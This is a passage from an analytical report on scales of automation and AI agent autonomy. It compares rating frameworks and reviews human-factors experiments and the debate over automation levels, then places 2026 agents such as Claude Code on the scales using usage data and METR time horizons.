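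If each level includes the abilities of the levels below it, as Mirsky's description of L3 suggests, an agent that can't tell when to hand over would have to stay at L2, however long it worked alone. Otherwise, one could argue for L4, because the agent can work continuously and the owner can override it at any time.

Mirsky is mainly interested in when a machine should disobey, as a guide dog does when its owner tells it to walk in front of a car. A vacuum cleaner at L2 might stop for a small animal despite an order to continue. In such cases it is hard to separate the autonomy a system is granted from the autonomy it takes against instructions, because the designers permit the machine to refuse but the user does not.

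In the four-dimension profile, the coding agent rates A.3 because it does most of the work alone but still needs the owner for some critical decisions. It rates GC.4 because it can divide a large programming job into many connected parts. G.2 would fit if it could only write programs, but it can use code for many other kinds of work, so G.3 fits better.

Efficacy is harder to rate because none of the three environments fits. The agent changes a real shop's software, so its environment is not simulated. It isn't mediated, because no person has to carry out the agent's decisions, and it isn't physical, because the agent doesn't handle objects. With intermediate impact, the agent would be at E.2, E.3 or E.4, depending on which environment is chosen. E.3 is a compromise and matches the rating Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

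The other three scores match too. The levels are so broad that a 2026 coding agent that can work for hours on a large task has the same profile as a much less capable system from 2024.

If the owner switches to manual mode, the model and its tools stay the same, but its rating on the ten-level scale falls from 7 to 5 for most actions. In the profile, its autonomy also falls, while its goal complexity and generality stay the same. Manual mode doesn't fit well at any level of Feng and colleagues' scale. The agent still does the planning, as it would at level 3 or 4, but needs approval before it acts, as it would at level 1.

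The four ratings are consistent because they measure different properties. The agent can act without approval (level 7) and still be poor at recognising its limits (L2). A thermostat with a light is also at level 7, but it would rate GC.1 because its goal is much simpler and G.1 because it can do only one thing.

Even two scales meant to measure autonomy may not correspond level for level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, treats A.3 as equivalent to level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user is a collaborator. But Claude Code in auto mode is at A.3 and at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user is an approver. A.3 requires a person's input for critical decisions, which a collaborator, a consultant or an approver could provide.

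### Why profiles may have no single order

One system clearly ranks above another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, Waymo's car and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rank above AlphaGo, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above ChatGPT-3.5.

The other three pairs can't be ranked from tool to agent, because each system scores higher than the other on at least one dimension. AlphaGo was more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but scored lower on everything else. Waymo's car scores higher than both language models on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality.

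Adding up the scores would put Waymo's car first with 14 points, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 13, ChatGPT-3.5 with 10 and AlphaGo with 7. But a simple sum treats every step on every dimension as equal. If generality counted double, Waymo's car and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would tie at 16. If it counted triple, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would lead by 19 to 18. The order at the top depends on the weights, which the framework doesn't specify.

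People making decisions still need a way to combine the scores. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* rates agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how sensitive their data is and whether people can undo their actions. A single 3 puts an agent in the highest risk tier. Averaging would hide that 3, since one 3 and eleven 1s average less than 1.2. The rules also include an average, but it never changes the tier, because any score above 1 already rules out the lowest tier. This is a cautious way to choose safeguards, though it doesn't show which of two agents in the same tier is riskier.

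Staufer and colleagues instead required every agent in their index to meet a minimum standard for each of autonomy, goal complexity, interaction with its environment and generality. For goal complexity, an agent had to be able to use tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions. Waymo's taxis could not have qualified because they only drive, even though they probably have more autonomy than many of the agents in the index.

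People can use minimum scores to draw a line between tools and agents without putting every system in a single order. But anyone who claims that AI is an agent, not a tool, has to say which dimensions matter, because the choice changes the result. If the line were between levels 2 and 3 of autonomy alone, AlphaGo would be an agent and ChatGPT-3.5 a tool. If it were between levels 2 and 3 of generality alone, ChatGPT-3.5 would be an agent, and AlphaGo and Waymo's car would be tools.

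## Checking whether a level predicts how people and machines perform

A level describes how a person and a machine share a job, but it would be more useful if it also predicted how well they will do it. Someone choosing between an undersea robot that recommends which valve to close and one that closes the valve itself wants to know which will stop more leaks and which will leave the operator better prepared if the robot breaks down. If robots at levels 3 and 7 performed alike in both respects, knowing their levels would do little to help with that choice.

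Experimenters have mostly measured four things. Routine performance is how well the person and the machine do the job together while the machine works. Failure performance is how well the person copes when the machine stops working or makes a mistake. Workload is how demanding the person finds the job. Situation awareness is how well the person knows what is going on, including what the machine is doing. For example, the crew of Asiana flight 214 had lost part of their situation awareness when they missed the change in their autothrottle.

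### Dividing one task in different ways

In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a simulated control task with various amounts of help from a computer. Endsley and Kaber divided the task into four functions: monitoring displays, thinking of options, selecting one and carrying it out. The levels differed in whether the person, the computer or both performed each function. The automation also failed several times, so the experimenters could see how well people recovered.

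People's performance improved most when the computer carried out the action, but only while the computer was working. After a failure, people recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. People had a lower workload and higher awareness when the computer selected the option, but their performance improved only slightly.

Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer thought of options together than when either did so alone. An engineer using a scale that puts shared work halfway between manual and automatic work would expect a result in the middle. In this experiment, which function the computer took over mattered more than how much it did in total.

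### Combining 18 experiments

Many researchers expect more automation to help while it works but do more harm when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues illustrate it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* with a navigation aid for surgeons. A more automated aid should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but hurt their performance more than a simpler one would if it fails.

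They had tested this idea in 2014 with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate experiments. It covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Within an experiment, a system ranked higher if it did more of a given function, also took over a later one, or both. For example, a hospital system that recommends a drug ranks above one that only makes a diagnosis. These rules can't rank a system that does a lot of an early function against one that does a little of a later function, which is also why some profiles have no single order. None of the 18 experiments included such a pair.

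The researchers then used Kendall's tau to test whether the results followed the same order as the systems' levels of automation. Tau is the number of pairs of systems that come in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that come in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. It ranges from −1 to 1. If people do significantly better with the most automated of three systems than with the other two, which tie, tau is 0.82.

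| Measurement | Experiments | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | Better |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower |

The gain in routine work is the best supported of these results. The result for workload just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and awareness fell in only five of the 11 experiments and rose in two. Tau measures how consistently results rise or fall, not by how much. In an experiment with two systems, any significant improvement gives a tau of 1, whether it saves a second or a minute.

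The 1999 experiment was one of the 18. Its tau for performance after a breakdown was almost zero (0.03), even though people had recovered less well when the computer had been carrying out the actions. Giving each system a single rank hides the effect of that one function.

In the meta-analysis, each increase in automation seemed to bring some extra risk when the machine failed. This gave little support to some researchers' hope that a medium level would provide most of the benefit with few drawbacks. An engineer would therefore have to weigh the routine gain against how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do, which can't be determined from the level alone.

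### A threshold between informing and choosing

The meta-analysis also suggested that one step matters more than the others, the step from automation that only gathers or analyses information to automation that helps to choose an action. In the six experiments that compared the two, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, so both the gain and the loss were more consistent than in the full set of experiments.

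A plausible explanation is that people keep track of a situation better when they have to choose what to do. A doctor who works out a treatment has to think about the patient's symptoms, while a doctor who receives a system's recommendation can accept it without doing so. If the system then breaks down, the second doctor has more to learn about the patient before taking over.

This would be a measured threshold on a graded scale, which the numbering of the levels doesn't provide. A recommendation already helps with the choice, so on the ten-level scale the threshold would be around levels 2 to 4, where the computer goes from listing valves to recommending or picking one. That is surprisingly low, because the person still approves every action at those levels, and a sensible line between tools and agents would come just before or just after level 6. The threshold also reflects a change in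 people, who become worse at taking over, and doesn't require the machine to become a different kind of thing.

The evidence for the threshold is thin. The researchers looked for it after seeing the results, and only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the figure of −0.90 is an average of two results. Both experiments used students and were the work of people who also wrote the meta-analysis. It makes more sense to treat the threshold as a good hypothesis than as an established law.

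*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) gives some independent support to the idea that people stay more alert when a choice remains theirs. In one condition, the computer found and identified a target, and the pilot kept final control over releasing the weapon. In another, the task was fully automatic. Pilots responded faster in a monitoring task when they had kept control of the weapon. The experiment compared only two degrees of automation, so it could not show that the step from pilot control to full automation has a larger effect than other steps.

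Other experiments point to a different step. In the 1999 experiment, the loss came from people no longer carrying out the actions themselves, and their awareness improved when the computer made the selection. In cars, the important change seems to come when the driver no longer has to watch the road. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that highly automated driving differs markedly from adaptive cruise control because the driver can attend to something else. With either system, drivers who did so were less aware than in manual driving. The step that matters may therefore depend on the job, which would make it hard to mark one threshold on a general scale.

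### Experiments with nuclear operators

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubt that results from students apply to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they note that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. Only one of the four, which tested air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

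Jamieson and Skraaning had also reanalysed four studies in nuclear control room simulators, as they describe in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In a 2009 study, automation took a plant from a cold start to half its reactor power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers used measures of awareness and performance, video, interviews and an expert observer's judgement to look for moments when operators had lost track of events. They found 17 probable cases. After experts had examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

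In another study, from 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect performance during failures, awareness or workload. The test was weak because most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone instead of in crews, and they did not have to use the automated procedures.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports another experiment, which was closer to real work. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their awareness increased with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The predicted changes in workload and in performance when the automation failed didn't appear either.

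Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the computer system that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. A valve in the plant failed to close, and a better guidance system should help people deal with that. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the guidance system itself stops working or gives wrong instructions.

They also objected to the measure of awareness, which required crews to judge which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during failures, and eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. Finally, the crews' own ratings of how far automation had left them out of the loop followed the predicted pattern, but Jamieson and Skraaning had given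 these ratings little weight.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and remained sceptical. But the objection about the valve seems decisive on failures, because an experiment in which the automation never fails cannot show what people do when it does. Even so, Wickens and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether the trade-off holds in real control rooms, because so few experiments have used professionals. A nuclear plant designer who relies on the 2014 averages is extrapolating mainly from students who had briefly practised a laboratory task.

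### The argument over abandoning levels

David Kaber, who ran the 1999 experiment with Endsley, reopened the question in the lead article of a 2018 special issue on automation. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises the article and the responses. Kaber acknowledged several criticisms, such as that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome, but wanted to improve the levels. In an example based on SAE's scale for cars, Kaber gave people a larger role at level 3 than SAE does, especially in navigating, monitoring the surroundings and intervening.

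The extra detail was meant to make predictions possible. Kaber (2019) explains in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* that a description of each level would state what the level implies for the driver's performance, workload and awareness, both normally and when something goes wrong. An entry for level 3 might then include how long drivers usually take to regain control, which SAE's definition doesn't include.

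Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would help. By their account, Kaber defended keeping levels because they are handy and because researchers have nothing better to offer designers. They replied that a model that predicts badly isn't handy, and that a lack of alternatives is no reason to keep it. Kaber had also argued that abandoning levels would discard something valuable along with their faults. Jamieson and Skraaning responded that the approach had already had 65 years to develop, counting from early work on dividing tasks between people and machines.

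They also had evidence from aviation and oil drilling. Several airlines began with policies that ranked cockpit automation in fixed levels, but after using them, rewrote them to let pilots choose a suitable combination of systems. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the flight management computer on and off in many combinations, and these don't fit a single ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

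A defender can reply that this counts only against giving a whole cockpit a single number. The autopilot and the automatic thrust could each have their own rating, as in the four-function model of 2000. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated this reply. They argued that if every combination of functions and circumstances needs its own profile, the result describes particular cases and no longer gives designers a general prediction. Separate ratings can therefore help describe a system accurately, but they don't provide a scale for predicting its failure rate.

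Other participants took intermediate positions. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Sheridan, who co-wrote the 1978 scale, thought a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective", and expected design to keep relying largely on experience and trial and error.

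By 2019 Kaber was recommending levels mainly for the early stages of design, to identify possible ways to divide the work and estimate their effects. Engineers would then use other methods to test prototypes and watch how people used the finished system. This seems sensible, because a poor early estimate does less harm if somebody checks it before the system is in service.

### Advice to the Pentagon

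The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) was blunter, recommending that the US Department of Defense abandon levels of autonomy. The board advises the Secretary of Defense, and the task force that wrote the report had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and judged them not particularly helpful in design and even counterproductive.

A machine seldom stays at one level. A drone may follow its route by itself while a person studies its pictures and decides what it should look at next. It is then at two levels at once, and the division of work may change when it lands or loses its radio link. A specification for a "level 6 drone" therefore leaves out most of what its designers need to know.

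The task force was more worried about levels as a plan for development. Managers had turned Sheridan's descriptions into a series of increasingly difficult milestones and asked engineers for the computer functions needed to reach the next one. They paid less attention to what the person and the machine needed to do together. According to the Defense Science Board, this produced brittle systems that worked as planned in expected conditions but needed extra staff to compensate when conditions changed.

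It proposed that designers ask three questions instead. The first is which people a function serves, from the operator of one vehicle to the commander of the mission. The second is how the division of work changes between the start and end of a mission. The third is what an improvement makes worse elsewhere. For example, a planning program may find the most efficient route but make it harder for the crew to change a plan that turns out to be wrong.

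Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the 1978 scale. The Defense Science Board says that people often misread Sheridan's levels, which described the interaction at a given moment and were never a development plan. The board objected to giving a whole vehicle one level for a whole mission, not to the idea of degrees, and it calls autonomy a continuum from complete human control to delegation under light supervision. Its advice is based on the task force's observations of military programmes and on earlier research, not on an experiment that compared teams with and without levels, so it is better evidence that levels can do harm than of how often they do.

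### Whether the person and the machine can work together

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues wrote *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* in response to the task force's report, to attack widespread misconceptions about autonomy. Several of them had already proposed an alternative to levels of autonomy. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues observed that the usual methods for making people and robots cooperate all relied on these levels to judge the machine and divide the work. They argued that designers should concentrate on interdependence, the ways the person and the machine rely on each other while they work.

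Two robots at level 7 might differ in whether an operator can make up for their weaknesses. Both find a leaking pipe, close a valve and then inform the operator. One shows which valve it is moving towards and what it has detected about the leak, so an operator who knows that the valve is rusty can warn it. The other shows nothing until the valve is closed, so the operator can't warn it in time.

Even a robot that chooses the valve alone may need information that only the operator has, and the operator relies on the robot's sensors, so dividing the work more cleanly would not remove this difference. A design method based on interdependence would list these needs for each part of the job and then check whether the robot and its controls can meet them.

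Defenders of levels can accept all this and keep the level as one factor among several. In the 2018 debate, Endsley proposed a model in which the level of automation, the design of the interface and other factors influence how well people supervise a machine. The 2014 meta-analysis had found no evidence that clearer displays reduce the losses from automation, but cautioned that it had too few experiments to rule this out. Nobody in this exchange had shown by experiment whether interdependence predicts performance better than levels do.

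### Three checks on a rating

The disputes suggest some practical checks for anyone who has to rely on a level, whether for a control room or an AI agent.

In a 1998 nuclear study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six scenarios by their degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification from the simulator's records. They measured how often and for how long automatic controllers, safety systems and programs had been active, and compared this with what operators had done manually. The formulas they tried gave different answers, none of which matched the experts' classification, and almost any classification could be produced by the choice of formula. Nobody could say what the experts had been measuring, though they may well have agreed with one another.

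A simple version of this check is to have two people rate the same systems separately, after agreing which decision and which mode they are rating. The share of matching ratings can be misleading because some matches happen by chance. Suppose two raters assess 20 AI agents, each puts 16 at level 4 and four at level 3, and they agree on 16 of the 20. That is 80% agreement, but they would be expected to agree on 68% by chance, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives 0.12 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38. That is weak support for a rating that a safety rule depends on.

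Claude Code would be a good test case, since there are arguments for both L2 and L4 on Mirsky's scale.

A rater can list the main decisions in a job, rate each one at the start, middle and end, and see whether the rating changes. If it does, the range is more informative than an average. A rater can also check whether people behave the same way whenever a system has a given level. For partly automated cars, the evidence has been inconsistent. Some studies found that this automation led to an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving (Vasta and Biondi, 2025, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*).

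The only way to find out whether a level predicts failures is to make the automation fail. The nuclear dispute shows that the failure must be in the automation, not in the equipment it controls. The participants should be people who do the job, and they should have no warning of the failure. The system should first work well for long enough that they start to trust it. Experimenters also need to measure routine performance, because a level that leads to more losses after a failure may still be worth choosing if failures are rare.

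An experiment could use the online shop that charges tax twice. One group of owners gets an agent that only points out the faulty code, a second gets one that proposes a correction and waits for approval, and a third gets one that makes the correction and reports it. After a series of correct jobs, each agent makes the same mistake about the tax rules. The experimenters record how many owners notice and how many can repair the program with the agent switched off. They could also ask the owners beforehand how they see their own role.

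If the threshold from 2014 applies to AI agents, the owners' performance should drop most between the first group and the second, when the agent begins to propose what to do. If having to approve changes keeps people alert, the largest drop should come between the second group and the third. A shop that requires approval for every change is relying on approval to keep people alert, so it has reason to check whether it does.

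## Placing the AI systems of 2026 on the scales

Placing a system on these scales takes three kinds of evidence. The product's documentation shows how much autonomy its maker grants it, usage records show how much of that autonomy people use, and capability tests show whether the underlying model could handle more. The evidence is best for coding agents, because software engineers were the first to use agents on a large scale.

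### Thirty products rated from their documentation

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues placed 30 agents on Feng and colleagues' scale, which runs from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes.

| Type of agent | Products | Usual level | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 12 | 1 to 3 | Sends a request, waits for the result and sends the next request |
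| Browser agent | 5 | 4 to 5 | Gives it a task, then has few chances to intervene |
| Business agent, while someone designs it | 13 | 1 to 2 | Chooses what starts the agent and what it may do |
| Business agent, once it is running | The same 13 | 3 to 5 | Often nothing, because an event such as a new email starts the agent |

Business agents span the widest range of levels. When a company builds one with HubSpot's Breeze, an employee fills in a template and sets the agent's permissions. Staufer and colleagues put this design stage at levels 1 to 3. If a change in the company's data then starts the agent automatically, it runs at level 5, though the employee made the important choices in advance, much as a householder does when setting a thermostat.

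A chat assistant can also change level from one request to the next. ChatGPT answers an ordinary question at level 1, but its agent can operate websites at up to level 4 and needs the user's approval only for sensitive steps such as paying. Both start from the same chat window, so a user may not expect a request to have consequences outside the chat. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has the highest rating in the index, level 4 to 5, because once it has a task, it continues without asking the user.

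These figures don't measure how autonomous AI products are in general, because a product had to use tools three times unaided and reach at least level 2 to enter the index. This rule excluded simple chatbots. The level 1 ratings in the table are for the less autonomous modes of products that reach level 2 or higher in other modes.

Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and demonstrations and did not test how the agents behave. Seven of them filled in 45 entries for each product, and a second person reviewed every entry. They had to settle disagreements over only 37 of the 1,350 entries, but many entries were plain facts such as prices and release dates, so the low rate is weak evidence that two raters would agree on a level of autonomy. The companies had four weeks to correct mistakes, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

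Four agents that work autonomously, including Breeze, had no documented way for the user to stop them. Even level 5, the highest level of autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale, gives the user an emergency off switch. Either the documentation of these four products was incomplete or their users had less control than level 5 provides, and only a test could settle which.

The ratings describe products as they were on 31 December 2025. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 products had reached the highest levels of autonomy by then, but developers had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of those 13. Some products have changed since, including Claude Code, which now starts in auto mode on several paid plans.

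### How much autonomy users allow

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed records from Claude Code and from other companies' software that uses Anthropic's models. In Claude Code, it measured the length of a turn, which begins when the agent starts work and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but in January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. That cutoff had been under 25 minutes about three months earlier, and it fell somewhat after January. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Better models alone would likely have caused jumps, so users were probably also learning to trust the agent with longer tasks.

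Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn even though its user is no more involved. What users do during the work is a better sign, and this changed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the agent around ten times.

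Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect people finding the setting, since the agent asked for approval by default at the time.

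The agent also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. L3 on Mirsky's scale requires a system to decide when to return control to a person, so this is some evidence for that rating. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, so L2 is still the safer rating.

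To look beyond Claude Code, the researchers also sampled almost a million tool calls in other companies' software. A tool call is one use of a tool by the model, such as running a program or looking up a customer's record. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

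The 73% is probably too high. The researchers used Claude to label whether a person was involved, and when they checked the labels, they found that it sometimes marked a person as involved when none was. On the other hand, the records don't show what happened after a call, so they leave out any later human oversight, such as an employee reviewing the agent's work the next morning.

Claude also scored each call for autonomy and risk on scales from 1 to 10. Routine checks that a computer system was working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy but 4.4 for risk. A company that set its safeguards by autonomy alone would watch the routine checks more closely than the medical records.

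### Who makes which decisions

Approvals and interruptions show when a person steps in, but not who decided what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examines who made those decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026.

A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session. It sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution decisions (such as which file to change or which command to run), then attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Each session got a user's share for planning and another for execution. If the user made four of five planning decisions, for example, the user's share for planning would be 80%.

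On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. For example, the owner of the online shop that charges tax twice would typically decide that each order should be taxed once and that old orders need refunds, while the agent would decide where in the program to make the change and how to test it.

A single level can't express this division. On the 1978 scale, most planning would rate low and most execution high. Harari's phrase "make decisions by itself" fits the execution well, but in a typical session a person still makes most of the decisions about what the work is for. The shares come from counting decisions, so they don't reflect how important each one is. A decision that refunds are unnecessary could cost customers a lot of money, yet it would count the same as any other planning decision.

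The agent took about ten actions per user request on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average rose to about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, and fell to about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. People who seemed to be novices at the task got about five actions per request, and experts got 12. The same agent therefore does more on its own for someone who knows what to ask for.

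Both studies rely on one company's data about its own models, as classified by one of those models. If Claude tends to attribute its own decisions to users, the true share for users is below 70%. Anthropic compared some of the classifications with automatic records and found, for example, that over 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code did contain code changes. That supports the labels for the type of work, but a record of a code change doesn't show who decided to make it.

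The June study also covers only sessions in which a person takes part. Anthropic says the uses it left out, in which Claude Code runs without a person in the conversation, make up a substantial share of activity. These uses are likely to be the most autonomous, so the study's averages probably understate how much the agent decides overall. The averages also may not apply outside software, where results are often harder to check.

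### METR's time horizon

Usage records can't show what a model could do if people gave it more independence. The best-known measure of this is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). It is the time people take to do tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0, is then fitted to the results to predict the agent's chance of success from the human time. One way to write the curve is:

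P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1, so P is one half for any β.

For 80% success, (t/h)^β has to equal ¼, since 1 / (1 + ¼) is 0.8. The 80% horizon is therefore h divided by 4^(1/β). OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. METR found that its 80% horizon was about 25 minutes, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The first horizon is about 5.5 times the second, which gives a β of about 0.815. With that β, GPT-5 would have about a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task.

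The same curve gives a 99% horizon of only half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. But a company that wants to stop checking an agent's work may need close to 99% reliability, and the headline figure of over two hours doesn't show what length of task an agent can complete that reliably.

A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, and its chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

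### Why a time horizon is not running time

The hours in an AI's time horizon measure how difficult a task is for a person. METR rejects the common reading that an AI with a two-hour time horizon can work alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes. A thousand one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them separately.

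A time horizon therefore measures capability, not autonomy. It would stay the same if a company put the model into a product that requires approval at every step.

Anthropic compared the two kinds of evidence in February. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours with a 50% success rate, while 99.9% of turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 42 minutes. Anthropic concluded that people give models less independence than the models could handle. That may be right, but these figures are poor evidence for it, because a model could finish a five-hour task in a 42-minute turn. Anthropic also says that the two numbers are not directly comparable. Its other evidence is better, especially the smooth growth in turn length between model releases.

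### The latest horizons and their limits

Time horizons grew so quickly in 2026 that METR ran short of tasks hard enough to measure them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to show whether one leading model is better than another.

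The cause is that too few long tasks have reliable measurements of how long people take. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

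In November, METR added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. METR had put the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, which is less than a fourfold increase in a year.

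The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures in several ways to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the people who set the human times were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 40 hours might then be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

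Time horizons, like levels, can mislead anyone who assumes that equal steps on the scale are equally difficult. This is true even of accurate horizons, although hours and minutes look more exact than levels. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

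### Judgement and ordinary office work

Most of METR's original tasks had clear instructions and results that a program could check. Real jobs are messier, and METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results as reported by MIT Technology Review. METR's staff considered none of the new tests that models designed for AI systems useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they were improving, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

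*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capability.

AI systems' time horizons may be much shorter in office work than in tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the two companies. The forecast for September 2026 was a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes).

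Naam's comparison is imperfect because the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from Epoch's capability index, not measured by METR, and some of the tasks that employees set may have been impossible. But even a tenth of that forecast would be more than two and a half hours, compared with 12 minutes. Anyone deciding how much independence to give an agent should therefore test it on the actual job. A model that can work alone on a long programming task with automatic checks may need a person's advice every few minutes on a task that isn't clearly defined.

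### Personal agents that act unprompted

In 2026 companies began to sell the kind of personal assistant that Morris and colleagues had given as their example of level 5. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things without being asked, through accounts their owner has connected. In December, Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* reported that they were available to subscribers paying $20 a month. In October, CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's competing agent, within a month and a half.

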